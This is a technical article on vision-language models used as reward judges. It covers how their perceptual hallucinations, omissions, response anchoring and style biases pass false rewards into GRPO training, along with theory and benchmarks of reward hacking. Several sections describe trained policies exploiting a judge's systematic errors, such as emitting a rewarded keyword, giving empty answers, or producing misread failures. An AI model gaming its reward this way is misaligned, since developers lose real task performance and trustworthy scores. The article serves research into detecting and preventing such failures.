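# Hallucinating multimodal reward models and the errors they pass into training

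## Vision-language models as reward models and the errors they make

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text or a score. Developers use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about them, and increasingly to judge the work of other AI systems, such as a generated picture, an answer about a chart, or a recording of a robot arm. If the judge's score is used to train another model, the judge is called a reward model and the model being trained is called the policy. The policy produces several outputs, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. In the basic form of this loop, nothing checks the judge's reading of the image or video, so its mistakes shape the policy along with its correct judgments.

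### Why developers hand over the scoring

Vision-language models are used as reward models mainly because there are too many outputs for people to grade. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method described below, sampled 64 answers to every question, faster than any panel of people could grade them. The same problem arises in robotics. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that a single robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of recorded attempts. Each attempt must then be judged a success or a failure. Laboratories that rely on people typically compare policies on 20 to 30 trials, too few to tell with confidence which policy is better. Ranking answers by human preference also takes many judgements. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, drew on about 94,000 pairwise judgements to rank models' answers to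 495 questions about videos.

For some tasks, developers write a rule that computes the reward, but for many others this is impractical. For example, it is awkward to define kneeling in terms of a robot's joint angles. With a vision-language model as the judge, developers can simply ask "Is the robot kneeling?" instead of writing that rule.

The true objective is what the designers want, and people, a simulator or some stronger check can measure it. Training instead maximises a proxy reward, here the judge's score. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true objective stalls or falls. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for reward hacking in image generation by checking whether picture quality or diversity declines as the reward rises.

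### Four designs

The simplest design measures similarity. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers (embeddings) in a shared space, and its training pulls a picture and its caption close together there. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as a reward:

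$$R(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\|\,\|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\|}$$

Here $l$ is the description of the task and $\psi(s)$ is the picture of the current state $s$. The sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" was enough to train a simulated humanoid to kneel in every trial a human rater checked, though only with the largest public CLIP model. The same method never produced crossed arms, and produced hands on hips 64% of the time. Both poses look much like plain standing, and the researchers suspect CLIP could not tell the difference.

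Similarity has a second weakness. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, largely ignoring how the words relate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The instructions share almost every word, so their embeddings may lie close together, and an agent that takes the wrong pill may collect most of the reward for the right one.

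The next design attaches a scalar head. Developers take a vision-language model, replace the layer that outputs words with a small network that outputs one number, and train it on human choices. The model that Zhou and colleagues built, LLaVA-Reward, works this way for generated images. Its training data include pairs of images made from the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss:

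$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred output, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first output. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, while scoring it 2 points lower gives a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 7 has no fixed meaning on its own. The data record which output people chose but not why. If annotators tended to choose the longer answer, a reward model can lower its loss by favoring length, just as it can by using the picture.

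A generative judge writes its verdict as text. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called R1-Reward, which receives a question and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with the number 1 or 2. This takes far more computation than a scalar head. A hybrid design writes a critique and then scores it, so a poor critique leads to a poor score. Written reasoning makes errors easier to study because a false statement about the picture is visible in the text, whereas a scalar head may rely on the same misreading without leaving any trace of it.

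The success detector differs from the other designs less in its machinery than in its question, which is whether the robot or agent completed its task. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, adapted a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, for this purpose. It receives 16 frames of a robot's attempt and the instruction, and the system reads off the probability that the model's answer is "yes":

$$R(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \tau, I) > \alpha\big]$$

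The attempt $\tau$ earns a reward of 1 if that probability exceeds the threshold $\alpha$ for instruction $I$, and 0 otherwise. They set $\alpha$ at 0.8 because a plain yes-or-no answer had counted too many failures as successes. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, the yes-or-no answer classified 15 successes correctly, but it also classified 8 failures as successes and 7 successes as failures.

Those 8 acceptances are false positive rewards, given to outputs that fail the task, and the 7 rejections are false negative rewards, withheld from outputs that succeed. Judges differ in which error they make more often. *OSCAR* (2026), a project that generates video of robots, tested its success scorer on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. The scorer agreed with people on 78 clips. By the published rates, it passed about 5 of the 50 failures and rejected about 17 of the 50 successes. Navasardyan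 and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they read a strong open model's reasoning. The model tended to declare success when the evidence was ambiguous.

### From scores to an update

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n selection. The policy produces $n$ outputs, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A developer can show that output to the user or train on it. *VLAW* uses a similar procedure, in which the detector accepts or rejects each attempt and the policy learns to imitate all the accepted ones. With the plain yes-or-no answer, 8 of the 23 accepted attempts in the hand-labelled sample were failures, and each would have entered training as a demonstration of how to do the task.

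Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the whole spread of scores. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it for text, and Liu and colleagues carried it over to image generators. One training step in their version begins with a prompt. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in stages, 10 during training against 40 in normal use, until a picture appears. Ordinarily everything after the initial noise is deterministic. The researchers therefore add fresh randomness at each stage, which lets one prompt yield a varied group of pictures and makes the probability of each stage easy to compute. The reward model scores the finished pictures only. The algorithm then converts each score $r_i$ in a group of $G$ pictures into an advantage:

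$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. All the stages that led to the picture share its advantage. The update makes those stages more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy near its original state.

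A constructed example shows the effect of one misreading. The prompt asks for four apples, and the generator produces four pictures, none with the right number. Each picture is scored with the counting rule of Liu and colleagues, which is one minus the miscount divided by the number requested. They used an object detector to count, but in this example a vision-language judge does it and counts four apples in picture A, which has two.

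| Picture | Apples present | Apples counted | Score | Advantage | Advantage with a correct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

A, the worst picture, receives the largest update, in the wrong direction. The judge read B, C and D correctly, but the signs of their updates also flip because A's score has shifted the mean they are compared with. Best-of-n selection would also have picked A. The policy then draws more pictures like A in the next round, so the damage compounds with repetition.

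The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, which *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would give +1.5 and −0.5, leaving the signs unchanged.

Under this formula, when one output in a group of $G$ scores above all the others and the others tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ however narrow its lead, ignoring a small constant that many implementations add to prevent division by zero. In a group of 64 the advantage is 7.9, so a single false positive among 63 correctly rejected failures is very strongly reinforced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the general effect as a known bias, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose scores barely vary. Some researchers propose dropping the division, but this weakens the signal from hard questions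 that only a few outputs answer correctly.

Errors common to a whole group, however, do no harm at this step. If a judge overrates every picture by 0.2, the advantages don't change. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, as *JKO-GRPO* (2026) explains for robot policies. The judge's errors matter when they affect only some of the outputs for a prompt, and its average accuracy does not show whether they do.

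### Four faults behind a wrong score

"False positive" and "false negative" describe an error but not its cause. A judge can reach a wrong score in at least four ways, and researchers often call several of them "hallucination". It is useful to distinguish them because they need different remedies.

In perceptual hallucination, a judge model's interpretation or description of an image contradicts what the image shows. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a recording of a robot that was supposed to put an apple in a bowl. The gripper drops the apple after about 63 seconds, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, wrote in its verification step that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. It answered "success", which gave a reward of 1 when the correct reward was 0.

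The definition covers more than invented objects. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) distinguishes errors about objects (apples described as peaches), about their attributes (such as colour or posture), and about the scene (such as "to the right of" for something on the left). *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists wrong counts, such as two cars reported where there is one. The miscounted apples in the table are an error of this last kind.

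**Missing what is present.** Suppose a prompt asks for a kitchen with a clock on the wall. The generator draws a small clock near the edge of the picture, but the judge overlooks it and gives the picture 0.3 instead of 0.9, which is a false negative. An oversight can also produce a false positive, if the judge misses a flaw such as a sixth finger.

Some researchers also call omissions hallucination. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) divides object hallucination into "omission" and "fabrication". It traces omissions to weak confidence in what the visual features show, and fabrications to false associations learned from objects that often appear together in training data. Existing methods that reduced omissions often made fabrications worse. Both are perceptual errors, but only fabrication is hallucination in the strict sense.

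Totals rarely show which kind of error occurred. The *OSCAR* scorer rejected about 17 successes. Some of these rejections may be oversights, while others may come from a strict reading of its instructions, which allowed a pass only for tasks "fully completed as described".

**Failing to use the image.** RoboFAC-7B was built specifically to detect robot failures. Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failed and 30 successful attempts from its own source dataset, and it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failures. Its published accuracy of about 81% had looked respectable because about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. Used as a reward in GRPO, such a detector would mostly give every attempt in a group the same score of 0, which provides no learning signal.

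A judge may also perceive the picture correctly but base its score on something else. For example, it might count two cats in a photograph when asked directly, yet give 9 out of 10 to an answer that mentions three. This is response anchoring, in which a judge accepts what an answer says about an image even though its own perception is correct. Experimenters can test for it by altering the picture and checking whether the score changes. A related but milder error occurred when Gemma-4-31B-it judged a robot recording in which a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer. Its reasoning included the relevant question, whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but it passed the attempt without answering it.

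Some errors fit more than one heading. In another recording, three cameras filmed a gripper that never closed on a bunch of grapes. In one camera's view the grapes appear to be between the jaws, but the other two views show them on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it stated that the grapes were inside the jaws and answered "success". This is a hallucination by the definition above, because the images taken together contradict the statement, but it is also a failure to use the other two views.

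**Preferring a style.** A judge can read an image correctly and still favor an answer for its length. For example, two answers might both correctly identify a bus in a photograph as number 42, but the one that adds three pleasant sentences about the street scores 8 while the other scores 6. This bias does harm when the longer answer says 47 and still scores higher. Zhang and colleagues tested a correction that divides the predicted reward by the logarithm of the answer's length. They also used RMBench, a text-only benchmark whose hardest setting pairs a better answer with a worse one in a more attractive style.

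PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated images, gives one number for both visual quality and fidelity to the prompt. If the prompt asks for four apples, a glossy picture of three can therefore outscore a plain picture of four, even when the model hasn't miscounted. Whether that is a fault depends on the true objective. Someone who wants attractive pictures may be content with it, but for someone who wants the right number of apples, the score trains the policy to improve visual quality instead of getting the count right. This preference comes from how the reward model weighs quality against fidelity, so a model with better perception would still have it.

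## Theory: why optimisation favours a judge's mistakes

The harm from false positives depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and the judge accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 failures. About 68% of the 140 rewarded attempts are therefore failures, even though 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct.

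If half the attempts succeeded, the same judge would reward 450 successes and 50 failures, so only 10% of its rewards would go to failures. The problem is therefore worst for a weak policy or a hard task. In the earlier example, accepting all 50 successes would barely help, because 66% of the rewards would still go to failures. To reduce that share to half while accepting 90% of successes, the judge could accept at most 4.7% of failures.

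### Where training with a KL penalty ends up

Most training runs maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which for a single prompt is:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

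Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(y)$ the judge's score for output $y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call exponential tilting:

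$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

Each behaviour's new probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that everything adds up to one.

In a constructed example, successes initially make up 5% of outputs and receive an average reward of 0.9, because the judge wrongly rejects one in ten. One kind of failure initially makes up 1% and receives 1.0, because the judge always classifies it as a success. The remaining 94% are ordinary failures, which average 0.05 because the judge accepts one in twenty.

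| β | True successes | Misread failures | Other failures | Judge's average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 21% | 17% | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| 0.14 | 69% | 28% | 3% | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 35% | 0.2% | 0.93 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 60% | under 0.1% | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 97% | under 0.1% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

As β falls, true success rises from 5% to a peak of about 69% and then drops to 3%. Tilting multiplies the ratio between any two behaviours by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Successes score 0.85 above ordinary failures, while misread failures score only 0.1 above successes. At β = 0.2, the larger gap multiplies the ratio by 70 and the smaller one by 1.6. Mild optimisation therefore mostly removes ordinary failures, and most of their probability goes to successes, which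 began five times as common as misread failures. Once the ordinary failures are gone, further optimisation moves probability from successes to misread failures. At β = 0.02, the smaller gap multiplies the ratio by 148. The two behaviours are equally likely at β of about 0.062.

The judge's average score rises all the way down the table, but its accuracy falls from about 94% on the starting policy's outputs to about 3% on the last row's. The judge itself doesn't change, and it would have done well in a test on a fixed set of outputs.

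The example depends on the misread failure scoring higher than a real success. If both scored 0.9, real successes would remain five times as common as misread failures, and the true success rate would level off at 83%. If the misread failure scored 0.8, real successes would eventually dominate. But a success detector that outputs only 0 or 1 can easily favour the failure, because false negatives lower the average score of real successes below that of any failure it always accepts.

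The model also has to produce the failure that the judge misreads before training can reinforce it. Tilting multiplies a behaviour's starting probability, so a behaviour that starts at zero stays at zero. A behaviour that appears in 1% of samples is common enough to be reinforced, because nearly half of all groups of 64 samples would contain at least one instance.

### Errors that average out and errors that a policy can learn

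In the table, the judge's occasional acceptance of ordinary failures does almost no harm. Over 1,000 samples of each, it rewards ordinary failures about 50 times and successes about 900 times, so the updates favour success on average. Only the failure that the judge rewards every time comes to dominate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic errors. An error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends at most on whether the output is right, and systematic if it depends on anything else about the question or the output, such as a keyword in the answer.

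The base-rate example shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy learns to imitate whatever the judge accepts, in the accepted proportions. If every failure has the same 10% chance of acceptance, each round multiplies the odds of success by nine. The success rate rises from 5% to 32%, then to 81% and 97%. Now suppose a second judge has the same error rates on the original attempts, but it always accepts one kind of failure, which makes up 10% of the original failures, and rejects all the others. The success rate again reaches 32% after the first round, but then it falls to 30%, then 28%, and continues to fall.

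For random errors there is a fairly complete theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO on a task with right and wrong outputs. With $p$ as the probability of a wrong output, they derive:

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

TPR is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, FPR is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so wrong outputs die out if $J$ is positive, with noise only slowing the process, and take over if $J$ is negative. In the base-rate example $J$ is 0.8, so training should succeed even though 68% of the first rewards go to failures. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python problems and flipped rewards at random, its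 accuracy rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted.

That result needs qualification. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect reward checks for language models, found that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. Tilting explains why a penalty has this effect. Random errors shrink the average reward gap between success and failure from 1 to $J$, which changes the policy in the same way as keeping a perfect judge and raising the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/J$. False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. In the Python experiments at $J = 0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Huang and colleagues report the same asymmetry for vision-language rewards.

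Systematic errors can be far worse. Egashira and colleagues trained language models on sums of decimals, where they could check every answer exactly, and then planted flaws in the check. When the check rewarded any output containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. The model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number in place of the code's output. Rewarding the word "Certainly" instead left accuracy stuck at about 64%, because a model can open with that word and still do the sum. A systematic false negative, which marked correct answers wrong if they contained a certain formatting mark, only slowed training, because the model learned to avoid the mark.

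The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly, and training could collapse even when false positives were very rare at the start. How often the policy already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought were better predictors. The policy did not learn to exploit a version of the flaw that fired only half the time. When language-model judges have natural flaws, collapse also depends on whether the policy discovers them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 otherwise similar runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted.

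An image judge's misreadings are probably systematic. A judge with fixed weights and no randomness in its decoding gives the same picture the same score every time, and it probably gives similar pictures similar scores. If a robot repeats the pose in which the gripper seemed, from one camera, to hold a bunch of grapes, the judge is likely to repeat its mistake. Averaging ten of the judge's answers reduces the randomness from sampling, but it doesn't correct a misreading that all ten share. It is harder to say how fast such an error would spread. Gupta and Joshi found no theory like that of Rad and colleagues that covers errors a policy can exploit under GRPO.

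### Early measurements of overoptimisation

The rise and fall in the table has a well-known precedent in text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before the true objective suffers. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of its comparisons. When they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

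Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures the early gain and $b$ the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

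They also worked out that simple noise cannot produce the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a one-point increase in the proxy score brings an expected true gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length no longer tracks quality. The misread failure in the table is similar, because it is too rare at first to affect the judge's measured accuracy.

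*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. None of these experiments involved images, and the gold model was only a substitute for people. The formula's general shape probably applies to image judges too, but there is no reason to expect the same constants.

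*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a safe proxy is very hard to design. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They proved that when every possible mixture of behaviours is open to the policy, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, which no image judge comes close to doing. However, the theorem establishes only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make it.

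### The KL penalty as a brake

In the constructed example, a developer would want β = 0.14. But the judge's score keeps improving well past that point, so finding it requires a separate measurement of true success. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. When the policy had moved a given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

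How far is it safe to go? Aouad and colleagues give an answer for reward models trained on preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they proved that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving much further than $\log(pM)$ from the starting policy therefore buys nothing and risks overoptimisation. More data helps surprisingly little. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by less than 40%. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the peak gain did grow roughly with the square root of $\log M$.

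The proof assumes that the true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the labels compare those true rewards, with at most random noise. These assumptions may be approximately right for a scalar-head model trained on the choices of careful people. They fail if the labels come from a vision-language model that misreads the pictures. The proof is also of little use for a general model that a developer prompts to act as a judge, because there is then no $M$ to put into the formula.

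Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty is enough by itself. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error. Suppose the error is independent of the true value, both have light tails (extreme values are very rare) and the true value has no upper limit. Then relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. If the error has heavy tails, some policies achieve an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it. Such a policy has only a $c/t$ probability of producing an output whose error exceeds a huge threshold $t$. This adds about $c$ to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The two text reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

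A success detector's reward can't exceed 1, which rules out this extreme case but not the collapse in the table, where no reward exceeded 1 either. The reassuring half of the result doesn't apply there, because it assumes that the true value has no upper limit and that the error is unrelated to the true value. False positives violate the second assumption because they occur only when the true value is low.

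### Can reward errors help?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 pull in opposite directions. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove that some reward errors do no harm and that some even speed up learning. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, and start from how the policy's preference for each output changes. In the simplest case, the logit of output $y$ (its raw score before conversion to a probability) grows at the rate

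$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward.

An error therefore usually does little harm if the wrong score is below the starting average, because the output wouldn't gain probability. The exception is when the best output wrongly gets such a low score. Errors on very improbable outputs are also harmless for a time, since the factor $\pi(y)$ is tiny.

Less obviously, some of a judge's errors can help training. Suppose a generator asked for four apples draws four in 1% of its pictures, three in 20%, and something useless in the rest. If the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the values Shang and colleagues use in a simulation, the average reward is −0.62. The logit for three apples then grows at a rate of 0.284, more than 17 times the rate of 0.016 for four, because three-apple pictures are more common. The policy moves towards three apples and can stay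 there for a very long time. A judge that wrongly gave those pictures −1 would prevent this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. For the same reason, a moderate score for a common bad output is harmful, even when the score is too low to cause reward hacking.

The theorems assume a single prompt, a finite list of outputs, a policy that is linear in fixed features, exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. The theorem about time saved also requires outputs that share no features. The judge can be any fixed scoring function, including one that hallucinates, but the assumptions about the policy don't hold for an image generator. Such a model learns many prompts at once from small groups of samples, and pictures of three and four apples have much in common. According to the paper's analysis, this kind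 of similarity can remove the trap, and with it the benefit of the error.

The result on improbable outputs only seems to contradict the tilting example, because it guarantees safety for a limited time and the required rarity grows exponentially with that time. With features of length 1, a reward error of 1 and a tolerated change of 0.1 in the policy, the initial probability of the misread outputs must be below about 1 in 110,000 for one unit of training time and below 1 in 2.4 billion for two. The guarantee does not cover a misread failure that starts at 1%. GRPO further weakens the case for safety by giving a lone false positive an outsized advantage.

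The theory has so far been modestly useful in practice. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared ways of predicting which reward model would work best. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to their theory usually improved the predictions, but the correlation between the predictions and the true gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

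Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a much gloomier conclusion: some distortion is unavoidable under any realistic evaluation. Their model comes from the economics of employment, where workers neglect the tasks that nobody measures. An output has $N$ qualities, the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, and the AI system divides a limited budget of effort among all $N$. The designers give quality $i$ the weight $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it $r_i$. The system behaves as if its own weights were

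$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 as the degree to which the evaluation, and not the designers' real aim, drives behaviour. More effort always improves a quality, but with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that the uncovered qualities never get more effort than they should, that they get less whenever every quality receives some effort, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal.

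For instance, suppose a picture has two equally important qualities, the right number of objects and natural lighting. Each improves with the square root of effort, and the judge scores only the number of objects, with $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The ideal is to split effort equally, but the system puts 80% into the number of objects and 20% into the lighting, which lowers total quality by about 5%. An "inevitable" loss can therefore be small. Its size depends on $\lambda$, which designers would have to estimate from behaviour.

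Several of these assumptions suit an image judge quite well. Pictures have many qualities, and a single score can't convey them all. The assumption of a fixed budget is more doubtful, because training that improves object counts may also improve layout. Wang and Huang accept that such links between qualities would weaken the effect but not remove it.

Wang and Huang's result conflicts less with that of Shang and colleagues than it seems to. Wang and Huang compare the final allocation of effort with an ideal one, while Shang and colleagues ask how fast training improves the true reward. An error could speed up learning and still leave the lighting neglected. The bigger limitation for image judges is that Wang and Huang's theorem concerns qualities that the evaluation leaves out. It applies to a judge that never looks at the background or ignores the picture altogether, but not to one that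 counts two apples as four. In that case, the evaluation covers the quality in question, but the reward no longer rises with it, which violates an assumption of the model. Wang and Huang's main remedy, covering more qualities, wouldn't correct that count.

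## Benchmarks: how often reward models misread images

Researchers usually test a multimodal judge on preference pairs. Each pair has an image, a question and two answers, one of which is known to be better. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer, and guessing gives 50%. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) assembled 1,250 such pairs and tested 16 models on them. Of these, 749 concern hallucination, 318 concern reasoning about exam questions and diagrams, and 183 come from general requests.

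### Hard cases by design

Li and colleagues selected the hallucination and general pairs for difficulty. They had four small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge a large pool of pairs from existing datasets. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept a pair only if every model chose the worse answer in most of its judgments. They then checked the remaining 3,785 pairs by hand, at about 65 seconds a pair, and removed those with wrong labels, unclear pictures or answers that differed only in style. This left 932 pairs, so about three quarters of the small models' apparent failures could not be used as evidence against them.

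For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered college-level exam questions with images from MMMU-Pro and mathematics problems with diagrams from MathVerse. Li and colleagues paired answers of similar length, had GPT-4o draft a preference for each pair and checked it themselves. This produced 318 pairs from 1,204 candidates. Unlike the other pairs, these could be included even if no small model failed on them.

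The scores therefore don't measure how often the judges err in everyday use. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same mix of tasks, the judges did much better, and Google's Gemini models scored above 95%.

### Is perception the weak point?

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on the full benchmark, at 67.2%, followed by GPT-4o at 65.8%. Several models did much worse than guessing on the hallucination pairs. GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in 34.5% of them, Qwen2-VL-72B in 32.8% and Qwen2-VL-7B in 19.1%.

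Li and colleagues also tagged 895 pairs by type of error. They found 531 existence errors (an object wrongly said to be present or absent), 184 recognition errors (misread text, positions, scenes or faces), 69 attribute errors, 60 counting errors and 51 others. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of the recognition pairs, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. Larger models did better. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting fell from 74.1% with 7 billion parameters to 55.9% with 72 billion, a difference of about 11 of the 60 pairs. On reasoning, larger models' error rates were only 6 percentage points lower on average. Li and colleagues concluded that judges fail mainly at basic perception.

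The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Only the perception pairs were filtered, so they would have been harder than the reasoning pairs even if judges were equally good at both. Qwen2-VL-7B was also one of the four models used in the filter. Its error rates of 80.9% and 74.1% are high partly because it was tested on pairs it had already failed, which also inflates the gain from model size. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best judge overall, showed the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy on hallucination (72.5%) than on reasoning (64.2%).

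The filter explains only part of this result. If each model made mistakes independently, GPT-4o-mini should have done about as well on these pairs as on any others. It was wrong on nearly two thirds of the hallucination pairs, so models from different companies must share many of their mistakes. The effects of voting also suggest that the errors are systematic. When Li and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from the same model, GPT-4o improved by about 2 points, but Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B got 1.7 and 2.6 points worse. Voting makes a judge worse if it is wrong more often than right on the same pairs.

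The tags also describe the false statement in the rejected answer rather than the judge's failure, so an existence error may come from either perceptual hallucination or response anchoring. Tests that alter the inputs, such as MM-JudgeBias, are better suited to distinguishing these two causes.

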